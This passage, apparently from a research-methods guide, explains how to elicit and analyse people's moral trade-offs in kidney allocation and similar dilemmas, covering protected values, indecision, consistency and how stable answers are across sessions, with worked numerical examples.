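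6. Check summaries by recognition. Show each person two summaries, their own and one from a participant with different views, and ask which is theirs before asking whether it is right.

The analysis should compare groups and also follow individuals, since two people who switch in opposite directions leave the average where it was. Suppose 1,200 people take part, with 400 in each group, and half of each group picks patient A at the start. (The figures are invented, and for simplicity everyone answers the first round.)

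| Group | Picks A before | Picks A after | Changed their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument for years of life first | 50% | 62% | 24% |
| Argument for waiting time first | 50% | 48% | 22% |
| Unrelated task | 50% | 50% | 10% |

The two groups that heard arguments average 55% afterwards, 5 points above the third group. That difference has a margin of error of about 6 points and could easily be chance, so it would be careless to report that reflection moves people towards patient A. The 14-point gap between the two orders has a margin of about 7 points, so it is very unlikely to be chance. With 100 people in each group instead of 400, that margin would double to about 14 points, and the researcher might not have noticed the gap.

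More than a fifth of the people who heard arguments changed their answer (last column), twice as many as in the third group. These changes don't show up in the averages, but the arguments clearly made people think again. People's explanations can help sort the changes. "I hadn't realised that waiting damages the patient's health" is a reason Maria could accept, whoever raised it and whenever she heard it. But choice blindness shows that people can give good reasons for positions they never took, so the comparison between the randomised orders should carry more weight than the explanations.

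The researcher should decide before collecting data whether the first or the later answers will count, and publish both sets. If the later answers hardly depend on which arguments people heard or in what order, there is a decent case for using them as people's considered view. In the invented example they depend heavily on the order, so the researcher should report that between 48% and 62% of participants favour patient A, depending on which argument they heard first.

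## Recording refusals, indecision and values people will not trade

Some participants will hear every argument for each side and still decline to choose which patient should get a kidney. Disagreement and hesitation are pervasive in studies of kidney allocation, according to *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compares people's answers with those of language models. A forced choice records a hesitant participant as preferring one patient. If people can leave the question blank, the analyst has to decide what a blank means, and the result can depend heavily on that decision.

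### What a refusal does to the numbers

Suppose a researcher asks 100 people how much they would pay each year to save a forest from felling. Sixty-five of them name an amount, $40 on average, and 35 refuse. (The figures are invented.)

| How the analyst treats the 35 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | $40 | The 33rd lowest of the 65 amounts |
| Counts them as zero | $26 | Between the 15th and 16th lowest |
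| Takes them to mean "at no price" | Undefined | Between the 50th and 51st lowest |

In a town of 50,000 adults, the first two means differ by a total of $700,000 a year. The median is finite in every row because fewer than half refused, but it moves from the bottom quarter of the amounts people named to the top quarter.

A refusal rate of 35% is realistic, counting people who answer zero for something they value. In a 1990 study by Irwin and others, cited by Gregory and colleagues, that share of respondents either refused to say what they would pay for cleaner air or answered zero, while showing on other scales that they valued it highly. The zeros are more likely to mislead than the refusals because they look like ordinary answers, and only the other scales showed that they weren't. Gregory and colleagues suggest asking what the improvement is worth in money instead of what the respondent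 would pay. That may help with someone who thinks the polluter should pay, but not with someone who thinks money is the wrong measure.

Such a person may hold a *protected value*, one that its holder says may not be traded for any amount of another good. Baron and Leshner (2000) explain in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* that, in economic terms, the rate at which one good can substitute for the other is infinite. They point out that one such person makes the average rate infinite, whatever everyone else says.

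A weighted sum cannot represent a refusal to trade one value for any amount of another. Suppose Maria's brother holds that surgeons must never take a dying patient's organs without consent, and the model gives each year of life gained a weight of 0.10. If the model subtracts 100 for a violation, 1,000 extra years of life cancel out the penalty. Raising the penalty to 1,000 only raises the number of years needed to 10,000. When software fits the penalty to his answers and he rejects the violation every time, a larger penalty always fits a little better, so the estimate rises until it reaches whatever limit the programmer set, and the final number reflects that limit rather than the strength of his objection.

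His choices can't prove that he means "never", either. If no question offers more than 50 extra years, any penalty well above 5 predicts the same answers, so the researcher has to ask him.

### Protected values and taboo trade-offs

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca described protected values in 1997 as values that resist trade-offs, especially with economic goods. *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions* (Gregory, 2002) lists three properties that Baron and Spranca examined. People with a protected value tend to say that the amount of harm makes no difference, so one violation is as bad as a hundred. They also care about who does the harm, and they see a moral obligation that binds other people as well as themselves.

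The concern with who acts is the hardest of these to represent as a sum of outcomes. Baron and Leshner report that people who protect forests say they shouldn't buy shares in a company that fells them, even if the purchase wouldn't affect the share price or anyone else's behaviour. The forest fares the same either way, so no penalty on lost trees, however large, can reproduce their answer. Such people are also less willing than others to destroy one forest to prevent the destruction of several. Baron (1997) suggests in *Biases in the quantitative measurement of values for public decisions* that protected values may be part of a wider reluctance to separate consequences from the actions that produce them.

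Indifference to amounts is a poorer sign of a protected value, because people also respond only weakly to amounts when they buy safety for themselves. Baron cites a study in which people would pay only about 20% more for a car safety device that cut the risk of injury by 12 in 100,000 than for one that cut it by 4 in 100,000. People can also refuse a trade at any price for reasons that aren't moral. Maria may say that she wouldn't watch a horror film for any amount of money, without thinking that her brother would be wrong to watch one. A protected value differs because people think it obliges others too.

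In Philip Tetlock's account of *taboo trade-offs*, as Gregory summarises it, people object when asked to express one kind of value in terms of a fundamentally different kind, such as friendship in dollars, because they see the comparison as a threat to the organisation of society. Tetlock predicts that politicians who face such trade-offs will delay, avoid clear recommendations or hide their part in the decision.

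In an experiment that Tetlock and others published in 2000, people read about a hospital administrator deciding whether to pay for a child's liver transplant or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought worse of him if he deliberated for long, even when he chose the child. When he had to choose between two sick children, which Tetlock calls a tragic trade-off, long deliberation improved their opinion of him. Asking Maria to choose between patients A and B is therefore much less likely to offend her than asking how many dollars a year of A's life is worth.

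### Four reasons for not choosing

A respondent who says "I won't choose" may have a protected value, find the options equally good, be unable to rank them, or object to the question. The table gives a follow-up question for each possibility.

| Meaning | Follow-up question | Answer that supports this meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Protected value | "Is there any benefit, however large, that would make this acceptable?" | "No", even after the interviewer names some very large benefits |
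| Indifference | "What if A would gain one more year?" | "Then A" |
| Incomparability | "What if A would gain one more year? What if it were ten?" | "I still can't say" to one year, though perhaps "A" to ten |
| Objection to the question | "Is something wrong with the question, or with asking you?" | "Doctors should decide this", or "I'd need to know how ill they are" |

The questions about extra years apply the *small-improvement test*. If two options are equal, even a slight improvement to one should make it better than the other. Suppose Maria can't choose between A and B, but agrees that A with 21 extra years is a stronger candidate than A with 20. If she still can't choose between B and the improved A, she did not find the original pair equal.

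Philosophers disagree about how two options compare when a person can't rank them and the small-improvement test has ruled out a tie. Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two things can be "on a par", meaning comparable although neither is better and they aren't equal. One of her examples is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a dreadful painter. We can imagine a series of painters, each slightly better than the last, leading from the dreadful one to Michelangelo. Chang thinks no single small step could turn painters we can compare with Mozart into painters we can't, so Michelangelo must be comparable with him too. Others hold that such options are incomparable, or that it is vague which is better. The small-improvement test can't settle this dispute, but a survey doesn't need to, because on all these views the person has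 no ranking to report and recording a tie would be a mistake.

The test has a practical weakness. A respondent may ignore one extra year because it seems trivial beside everything else, so the researcher should first check that she prefers the improved A to the original. (People also change their answers to close questions when they see them again, which is a separate problem.)

People object to the question for different reasons. Gregory notes that they may feel they lack the information to choose responsibly, or that the decision belongs to elected officials. These people may have ordinary, tradeable values and would perhaps answer a different question. If the analyst codes them as holding protected values, the study will exaggerate how absolute the public's moral views are.

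### Whether protected values give way

Baron and Leshner suspected that many protected values are overgeneralisations, made with little thought about competing benefits. In their first experiment, an interviewer read 13 actions to 50 students and asked whether each was never acceptable, however great the benefits. The students said "never" 57% of the time, and 64% said it about removing dying patients' organs without consent. They then tried to think of benefits that would justify each action, and succeeded for 53% of the values they had protected. But they often kept their answer even after thinking of a counterexample, and gave up only about 10% of their protected values.

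A later experiment with 63 people included a proper comparison, in which some participants had to look for counterexamples on only half of the eight items. On those items the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34%, while on the others it hardly changed (46% to 47%). Across the experiment, people found 33 counterexamples to values they had protected. In 20 of these, they gave up some of a good to save more of the same good, such as one species to save several. Only nine involved exchanging it for something different. Baron and Leshner warn that earlier questions in the survey may have suggested the trades within the same good. Even so, Tetlock's distinction would predict this pattern, which means that people can refuse to trade a value for money and still accept some other trades.

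Small probabilities had a larger effect. In another experiment, 49 people judged whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might cause various harms, such as the extinction of a wild plant. The table shows how often they approved it when the benefit was certain.

| Chance of harm | People had said that no benefit could justify any harm, or that the wheat was unacceptable even without harm | People had not said this |
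|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 43% | 86% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 28% | 72% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 51% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% | 34% |

If a harm were infinitely bad, any chance of it would be infinitely bad too, and the middle column should contain only zeros. People may round tiny probabilities down to zero, so a final experiment also varied the number of harmful events from 1 to 125. Approval fell as the number rose, for protected values as well as others, although people who hold protected values often claim that amounts don't matter.

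Baron and Leshner conclude that protected values are "strong opinions, weakly held", but the evidence supports a more cautious conclusion. The samples were small and mostly students, and asking people to look for exceptions suggests to them that exceptions exist. Even so, about a third of the answers on the challenged items were still protected afterwards. Accepting a tiny risk also isn't necessarily inconsistent with holding a protected value. Someone can believe that surgeons must never knowingly take organs without consent and still accept a register that makes a mistake once in ten million cases, because the rule concerns what people knowingly do.

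The challenges also pushed in only one direction. Everyone had to imagine benefits that would justify the harm, but nobody who accepted a trade had to imagine a violation so bad that they would refuse it. This is a form of steering, so a study that uses such probes should challenge both the people who refuse trades and the people who accept them.

### Models that leave room for refusal

The most direct way to represent a protected value is a constraint. For example, the software removes every policy that takes organs without consent, then picks the best of the rest by a weighted sum. This works well for clear prohibitions, but it leaves no policy to choose if every available one breaks a constraint. In Baron and Leshner's study, respondents said that a choice between two protected programmes could always be avoided in 23% of cases, against 12% for unprotected ones. In 66% of the conflicts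 between protected programmes, they didn't think it immoral to sacrifice either one. An analyst who uses constraints should therefore ask people which constraint takes priority when two conflict. Because no real policy has zero risk, the analyst should also ask what probability of a violation they would tolerate.

Lexical priority always gives an answer. It ranks options by the most important value and uses the next one only to break ties, as a dictionary uses the second letter only when the first letters match. But exact ties are rare when the top value is a matter of degree, so lower values seldom affect the ranking. If safety has lexical priority, a policy with a one-in-a-billion lower risk of death beats one that saves thousands more years of life. Lexical priority also leaves no indifference point for a standard gamble that puts the top value at risk.

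A partial order suits people who can rank some pairs but not others. Suppose Maria says that a year of waiting is worth between one and three years of life, and won't be more exact. Patient A would gain 20 years of life, 10 more than B, but has waited four years less. A therefore ranks higher if a year of waiting is worth less than 2.5 years of life, and lower if it is worth more. Maria's range extends to both sides of 2.5, so the pair is left unranked. If A would gain 21 years, the break-even rate rises to 2.75 and the pair is still unranked, as in the small-improvement test. If A would gain 23, the rate is 3.25, which is above Maria's range, so A ranks higher. The hospital still has to give the kidney to someone when a pair is unranked, but it can use an openly stated rule, such as a lottery, instead of presenting an arbitrary number as Maria's view.

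In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) treat indecision as an answer that a model should predict. They first gave about 120 people 15 pairs of kidney patients who differed in age, drinking and number of young dependants. Half had to choose a patient, and the others could also "flip a coin". The more popular patient got 83% of the votes in the forced group. In the other group, the figure was 89% after dropping the coin tosses and 77% after counting each toss as half a vote for each patient, so neither method reproduced the forced result.

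The statistical test behind this comparison treats each person's 15 answers as independent, which overstates its certainty, but the result for one pair of patients is striking on its own. When a coin toss was allowed, 35 of 62 people chose it, 22 chose one patient and 5 chose the other. If the 35 had been indifferent, about 64% of people would have picked the more popular patient when forced to choose, but 54 of 60 (90%) did. McElfresh and colleagues describe a similar pattern for two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People forced to choose overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather toss a coin. They seem to notice the difference and think it too slight to decide who lives. For them, choosing a coin toss is a judgment about what is fair, much like choosing the option to treat people equally, so a questionnaire should list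 "a lottery should decide" separately from "I can't decide".

In a second study, 132 people answered 40 random pairs each with the coin available, and another 132 answered without it. McElfresh and colleagues fitted five models to each person's answers. Every model combines a utility function with a threshold, λ, for indecision. In the simplest, people tend to toss a coin when the gap in utility, *d* = *u*(A) − *u*(B), is small:

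P(A) = e^*d* / (e^*d* + e^−*d* + e^λ)

P(coin) = e^λ / (e^*d* + e^−*d* + e^λ)

With λ = 0.5 and Maria's gap of 0.2, she picks A 33% of the time, B 22% and the coin 45%. If the gap were 2, she would pick A 81% of the time, B 1% and the coin 18%. McElfresh and colleagues cite Chang for the idea behind this model, but parity as Chang defines it doesn't require a small difference. The model therefore fits near-ties better than it fits comparisons like the one between Mozart and Michelangelo.

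The other models predict indecision when the gap between the options is large, when both options are bad, when both are good, or when neither is better on every feature (the conflict model). No model was the best fit for most of the 106 people who tossed a coin at least once. The small-gap model was the best fit for 29 of them, the both-good model for 22, and a neural network, which doesn't explain why anyone hesitates, for 30. The conflict model was the best fit for nobody, though a looser version might do better.

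The differences in accuracy were small. For a typical person, the model in which both options are good assigned a probability of about 44% to the answers the person chose, compared with 41% for a standard model without a threshold and 33% for guessing among the three answers. With only 20 answers per person to fit, it would be rash to use the winning model to tell Maria why she hesitates. None of the five models represents a protected value or an objection to the question, so the follow-up questions are still necessary.

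The same problem appears when the respondents are language models. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 dilemmas. Allowing "equal preference" or "depends" in the abstract questions brought the two rankings closer. For one large Llama model, the rank correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. Allowing these answers in the dilemmas as well lowered the correlation to around zero or below for many models. Mahajan and colleagues left the neutral answers out of the rankings, and some models gave almost nothing else. The low correlations therefore mostly show that few decisive answers remained, a risk that also arises when researchers drop human refusals.

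### Consistent trades between lives

*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) provides the best evidence that people can trade moral goods much as they trade ordinary ones. In the study, 1,745 US adults judged how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The more enemy civilians the country bombs, the sooner the war ends and the fewer soldiers die. Participants could usually choose a compromise that sacrificed some civilians to save some soldiers, whereas most moral dilemmas in psychology offer only the two extremes. Each person judged 21 versions, in which one civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 soldiers. They then judged the same 21 again with a different account of whether the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

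The researchers checked the answers with the generalised axiom of revealed preference, which economists use to test whether a shopper's purchases at changing prices could come from one utility function. Suppose someone chooses to save 6 million soldiers and no civilians rather than 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. In another version, the same person chooses to save 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians rather than 7 million soldiers and no civilians. The first choice implies that the person prefers saving 6 million soldiers to saving 3 million soldiers and 1 million civilians, because they preferred it even to saving 4 million soldiers and 1 million civilians. The second choice implies the reverse, because the person turned down saving 7 million soldiers. Across the 21 versions, a person could violate the axiom up to 152 times.

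The table gives the results for the version in which neither the civilians nor the soldiers had wanted the war.

| | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who made compromises | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated random answers | About 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated answers that follow the sample's average response to the numbers | About 0% | 5% | 45 |

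People also changed their trade-offs for recognisable moral reasons. In a utility function fitted to the average answers, civilians had 61% of the weight when nobody had wanted the war, 80% when the soldiers had volunteered and 49% when the civilians had supported the war.

Guzmán and colleagues present this as evidence against the psychologist Joshua Greene's theory, in which an emotional alarm against harming bystanders acts as a command that people can't weigh against anything else. Greene objected that his theory allows for compromise. In *Reply to Greene* (2023), Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues answered that it can't explain consistent compromises. Elicitation doesn't depend on who is right, because a utility function can describe consistent answers whatever mechanism produced them.

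Someone with protected values can still pass the consistency test, however. A person who would never bomb a civilian would choose the same extreme all 21 times and pass perfectly, and 367 participants always chose the same extreme. The stronger evidence against protected values is that 71% of participants compromised in at least one of the two rounds. These people accepted some civilian deaths to save soldiers, so they weren't treating civilian lives as beyond any trade.

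But the war dilemma experiment traded lives for lives, the kind of exchange that people with protected values most readily accept, and the published design doesn't mention an option to refuse. The experiment gives no reason to expect similar consistency when people are asked how many dollars justify a civilian's death. Researchers who want to know whether someone refuses to trade at all should offer compromises and trades of the same kind, such as lives for lives, before they record a refusal. Adding "I would not make this choice" to the dilemma for a random half of participants would show how many of those who compromised consistently had answered only because they had to.

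## Testing whether the answers are stable

The war study checked whether each person's answers were consistent with one another, but not whether the person would give the same answers a week later. Most studies of moral choices can't show this either, because they question each person only once. Researchers can test it by repeating a question and measuring *response stability*, which is how often a person gives their own most frequent answer. If Maria is shown the same choice ten times and picks patient A eight times, her stability is 80%. It would also be 80% if she picked patient B eight times.

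### Ten sessions in two weeks

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs appeared in every session, and the researchers generated most of the others at random. To make the repeated pairs hard to recognise, they swapped the patients' left and right positions and shuffled the order of the features. They discarded any session in which someone gave the kidney to a patient whose life it would shorten.

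The researchers ran two studies and analysed the answers of everyone who completed at least 300 of the 600 questions. The first study had 19 people and showed each repeated pair once per session. The second had 52 and showed each repeated pair twice per session, so up to 20 times in all. The patients being compared in the second study differed in years of life gained, elderly dependants, years on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. The researchers designed three of the repeated pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide people.

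| Repeated pair, second study | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

In the second controversial pair, one patient would gain 10 years of life, has an elderly dependant and has waited five years. The other would gain 20 years, has no dependants and has waited three. They also differ in weight and in how much they could work. In the first study, stability on the three pairs meant to be controversial was between 89.7% and 95.3%, but only one of them produced much disagreement.

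Individuals varied widely around these averages. On each controversial pair, some people gave the same answer every time and a few answered almost at random. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six pairs.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause of unstable answers. People took longer over answers that departed from their usual one (for example, 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the second controversial pair). They also had to confirm each choice, and went back to change it less than 2% of the time. The closeness of the choice explained more. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers, the answers were less stable for pairs in which the model gave the two patients similar scores (the correlation between score gap and stability was 0.43 on the controversial pairs).

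They also fitted a separate model to each session and used it to predict the person's choice in each of the 5.76 million possible pairs. Two models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 79.6% of the pairs on average. Models of different people agreed on 73.4%, so people seem to agree with themselves across sessions only slightly more than they agree with other people.

That comparison is unfair to them, though, because the models of different people used all of each person's sessions, up to 600 answers, while each model in the same-person comparison used about 60. Fewer answers make a less accurate model, which lowers agreement even if the person never changes. To measure this effect, Boerstler and colleagues simulated respondents who applied one fixed rule to the same pairs without errors. Models fitted to different sessions of the same simulated respondent agreed only 88.6%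 of the time. So 11.4 of the 20.4 points of disagreement within a real person would have appeared even if the person had not changed.

The researchers take the remaining nine points as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. Some people probably do, but even a real person with fixed weights would waver on close calls, which the simulated respondents never did. A better baseline would add errors to the simulated answers at the rate measured on the repeated pairs.

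The samples were small and concentrated in the United States, and no participant had a personal stake in the outcome. Doctors' or patients' answers might be more or less stable. Only 29 of the 82 people recruited for the second study answered everything, and people who return for ten sessions are probably more careful than those who don't.

### What a stability of 86% means

Suppose Maria gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her answers are independent of one another. Two single sessions then disagree whenever one contains her usual answer and the other doesn't:

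0.86 × 0.14 + 0.14 × 0.86 ≈ 24%

In a study that found 86% stability, nearly a quarter of the answers on such a pair would therefore be expected to change if everyone answered once more. This estimate assumes that everyone is 86% stable. Stability varied in the kidney study, where many people never contradicted themselves, and even someone answering at random contradicts herself only half the time. This variation lowers the estimate to about 20%.

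The measure also makes unstable answers look more stable than they are. It can't fall below 50%, because one of the two answers must account for at least half of the total, and random answers usually score higher than that. The table gives the average score for someone who tosses a coin every time.

| Times asked | Average stability of a coin-flipper |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 6 | 66% |
| 10 | 62% |
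| 20 | 59% |

We therefore can't directly compare stability scores from a study with two sessions and a study with ten. A better measure is the percentage of pairs of answers that differ. If Maria picks A eight times and B twice, her ten answers form 45 pairs, of which 8 × 2 = 16 differ, or 36%. Someone who answers by flipping a coin averages 50% on this measure, no matter how many times they answer.

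Instability also limits how accurately a model can predict answers. If Maria picks A 86% of the time, a model that always predicts A is right 86% of the time, and no formula based on the patients' features can do better. Researchers who build film recommenders call the equivalent limit the "magic barrier". *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* defines it as the lowest error any algorithm can be expected to reach, given that users rate inconsistently, and sets out to measure it among users of a commercial film site. We would need a similar estimate to judge the heart transplant study, whose utility functions predicted 75.8% of the test answers. That would be close to the limit if respondents gave their usual answer 80% of the time, but rather poor if they gave it 99% of the time.

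How stable a person's answers are depends on both the person and the pair being compared. In the earlier worked example, Maria picks A 55% of the time when B has waited five years, and picks B about 86% of the time when B has waited fifteen. Maria is the same in both cases, so a claim that moral judgments are 86% stable means little without a description of the pairs.

A larger follow-up confirms that the stability of people's answers depends on the pair they are shown. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) analysed 404 people who each completed three to five sessions, usually about two days apart. The patients had eight features, and the six repeated pairs again appeared twice per session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the two pairs in which one feature favoured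 one patient and the remaining seven favoured the other.

Much the same team ran the follow-up, so it isn't an independent replication, but its sample is nearly eight times as large as the one in Boerstler and colleagues' second study. It has a similar dropout problem, with fewer than a third of its 1,410 participants giving valid answers in three or more sessions.

### Active learning seeks out the close calls

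Active learning favours near-ties, and the kidney studies confirm that people contradict themselves most on exactly those pairs.

The earlier search for Maria's weight on waiting began with a pair of patients that would tie at a weight of 0.25. Her true weight is 0.20, so she should pick patient A, but the pair is so close for her that she picks B 45% of the time. If she picks B, software that assumes no errors rules out every weight below 0.25, including the true one. Even if she answers every later question perfectly, the estimate can't fall below 0.25.

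A stray answer distorts the estimate less in Bayesian software, because the software doesn't discard any candidate weights. Suppose it starts with equal odds on weights of 0.20 and 0.30, and she would pick B 45% of the time under the first and 55% under the second. A stray B then moves the odds only from 50:50 to 45:55, and later answers can easily move them back.

How much this matters over a whole interview depends on the kind of instability the person has. Keswani and colleagues tested this in the active learning simulations mentioned earlier. They created artificial respondents, mostly with linear utility functions and random weights, and asked each up to 50 questions. They compared random questions with the boundary and Bayesian forms of active learning by measuring how well the fitted weights predicted 1,000 new choices.

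In one set of simulations, respondents changed their weights once, after 10, 20 or 30 questions. Some went from using every feature to using only one, some did the reverse, and others switched to entirely new weights. In another set, the software modeled answers as a weighted sum, but respondents used if-then rules, let the importance of one feature depend on another, or considered features missing from the software's model. The last set added noise.

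| Problem | Active learning still has an advantage | Active learning does no better than random questions, or worse |
|---|---|---|
| The respondent changes her weights | Five features: the Bayesian form often recovers within 10 to 20 questions | Ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions |
| The model has the wrong form | Few interactions or few missing features | Many interactions or missing features; if-then rules with few features |
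| Noise | Errors made after weighing up the options (Bayesian form) | Weights that vary from one question to the next |

After the weights change, the old answers distort the software's estimate, as they would if the questions were chosen at random. They also lead the software to choose the wrong questions next. The more answers it collected before the change, the longer it takes to recover.

The two kinds of noise are harder to tell apart in practice. With the first kind, Maria's weights stay at 0.10 for a year of life and 0.20 for a year of waiting, but she makes a slip after comparing the patients. With the second, her weights themselves vary, so a year of waiting is worth 0.15 to her in one question and 0.30 in the next. A researcher could try to tell them apart with two pairs of patients that have the same gap in utility. In one pair, both patients have waited equally long and the first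 would gain 10 more years of life. In the other, the first patient would gain 30 more years of life but has waited 10 years less. Maria's weights put the first patient ahead by 1.0 in both pairs, so if she only makes slips, her answers should be equally stable on both. If her weight on waiting varies, her answers should be less stable on the second pair, because only that pair differs in waiting time.

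Real people may not change in any of the ways the simulations assume, and Keswani and colleagues call for experiments that put both types of question to people. They suggest giving early answers less weight, but this helps only if the researcher already knows that early answers are unreliable. A cautious compromise is to use the Bayesian form and make about a third of the questions random. The random questions provide a fair test of the model. If a model fitted to the random answers predicts new answers as well as one fitted to the chosen ones, there is no reason to give Maria an interview made up of near-ties.

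### Is instability special to values?

People also sometimes rate the same film differently on different occasions. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this noise in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. In a second paper, Amatriain, Pujol and colleagues (2009) had people rate films again and used the new ratings to reduce the noise in the old ones, which made recommendations significantly more accurate. Re-rating every film would be impractical, so they also studied the gains from re-rating only some. A moral survey could likewise repeat only the questions where a second answer would help most.

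It is harder to say whether people are more inconsistent about values than about preferences. Changing a film's rating from four stars to five is a small adjustment, whereas giving the kidney to the other patient is a reversal. A study of moral dilemmas that used a rating scale shows how much the result depends on whether a researcher counts adjustments or reversals.

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether that someone should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again six to eight days later. The second time, 49% of the ratings were different. On average, 14% moved from one side of the neutral midpoint to the other, ranging from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, so they weren't just small movements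 around the midpoint. Another 11% of ratings moved onto or off the midpoint.

The reversals and the moves on and off the midpoint add up to 25%, close to the 20% to 24% for two sessions on the controversial kidney pairs. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the questions, scales and samples all differ. But it gives no reason to think that kidney choices are unusually unstable for moral judgments.

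People's answers to general moral statements aren't clearly more stable than their verdicts on single dilemmas. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two sets of retest correlations for the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much people care about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. (A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same positions relative to each other.) One set runs from 0.68 to 0.82 and the other from 0.46 to 0.75. The correlations for single dilemmas run from 0.55 to 0.74.

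The broad life priorities that Schwartz calls values are supposed to be steadier than this. In their paper on active learning, Keswani and colleagues mention the view that the instability comes from applying values to particular actions, as when Maria has to weigh extra life against waiting.

But part of any such difference would come from averaging. Suppose half of the variation between people's answers to one question is lasting and half is noise, so that the retest correlation is 0.5. Averaging ten such questions about the same value cuts the noise to a tenth, and the correlation rises to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 0.91. A questionnaire that averages many items will therefore look far more stable than a single choice between patients, even if people answer each item just as erratically. A fairer test would compare the questionnaire score with weights estimated from all of Maria's answers.

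A direct test would ask the same people to choose between kidney patients, between treatments for themselves and between films. Each option would have the same number of features, and the pairs would be random, so that nobody could produce the result by picking close calls for one topic and easy ones for another. The researcher would also have to allow for people's desire for variety. Maria may want a comedy today because she watched a thriller yesterday, even if her taste hasn't changed, but choosing patient A for a kidney yesterday is no reason to prefer patient B today.

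People clearly regard inconsistency in moral judgments differently from inconsistency in tastes. As Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out, they expect a reason for a changed moral judgment but not for a changed taste. In close calls, inconsistency arguably matters less to the person judging. If Maria finds two patients nearly equal, then by her own standard little is lost when the wrong one gets the kidney. But the patients themselves are not indifferent, as Boerstler and colleagues note.

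### Separating noise, indifference and a change of mind

Maria's answer may change between sessions for several reasons. She may have a steady view and sometimes misapply it, which is noise. She may be indifferent and pick a patient only because she has to choose one. She may have changed her mind or been in a different mood that day. A retest with only two sessions records the same changed answer in every case.

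Three sessions with each repeated pair shown twice per session can separate most of these possibilities.

| Cause | Two showings in one session | Sessions a week apart | Third session, among people who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Sometimes differ | Differ equally often | Half change back |
| Indifference | Differ about half the time | Differ about half the time | Half change back |
| Passing mood | Agree | Sometimes differ | About half change back |
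| Change of mind | Agree | Differ once | Few change back |

If a person's answers vary only because of noise, then after a change between the first two sessions, the third answer has a 50% chance of differing from the second, however noisy the person is. If Maria gives her usual answer 86% of the time and her first two answers differ, the two possible orders are equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that the second was her usual one. The chance that her third answer differs from her second is then ½ × 14% + ½ × 86%, or 50%. The result would be the same with 99% and 1%.

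This benchmark changes how to interpret Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's results. They brought 241 of their participants back for a third round to test whether the changes in ratings had come from thinking about the dilemmas. The odds of reversing a rating in the third round were about five times as high for people who had reversed it between the first two rounds as for people who hadn't. The researchers concluded that changes generally didn't last. But people who find a dilemma close will reverse more often than those who find it easy, so this comparison is weak evidence about whether the changes lasted. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that only about a third of the reversals went back across the midpoint. That is below one half, although the option of a neutral rating accounts for some of the gap. The results therefore look more like a mixture of noise and lasting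 change than noise alone.

Only 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a dilemma after thinking about or discussing it, and they accounted for 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People are often poor at explaining their own judgments, so this is weak evidence that the other reversals were made without reasons.

Showing each pair twice in a session makes it possible to estimate how many people changed. Let *w* be the share of people whose two answers within a session differ, and *b* the share whose answers differ between sessions. If people are equally noisy and a fraction *c* of them switch to favouring the other patient just as strongly, then

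*b* = *w* + *c*(1 − 2*w*), so *c* = (*b* − *w*) / (1 − 2*w*)

Suppose 18% of answers differ within a session and 24% differ between sessions a week apart. Then *c* = 0.06 / 0.64, or about 9%. Someone who saw only the 24% might think that a quarter of the participants had changed their minds. If 27% of answers differ between the first session and a third one a month later, *c* rises to 14%. This suggests that some changes build up over time, because passing moods would give the same figure for a week and a month.

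Both large kidney datasets contain the data needed for this calculation, because participants in Boerstler and colleagues' second study and in the 2025 follow-up saw the repeated pairs twice per session. Neither paper reports within-session and between-session results separately. The follow-up does report that models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were, with a correlation of −0.12, so there was slight lasting drift over the days of the study.

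The follow-up also shows why drift is hard to interpret. It divided people at the median on two measures, how stable their answers were and how well the models from successive sessions agreed. The 147 people who were stable on both relied more and more on their most important feature over the sessions. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, which would make the later answers better, or they may have been tired and looking for a short cut, which would make the earlier answers better. The 153 people who were unstable on both kept using many features but changed how much each one counted.

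Their fatigue explanation is testable. Each session took about 22 minutes, so tired people should use fewer features towards the end of a session and more again at the start of the next. People who have settled on a view should start the next session using about as few features as they did at the end of the last one.

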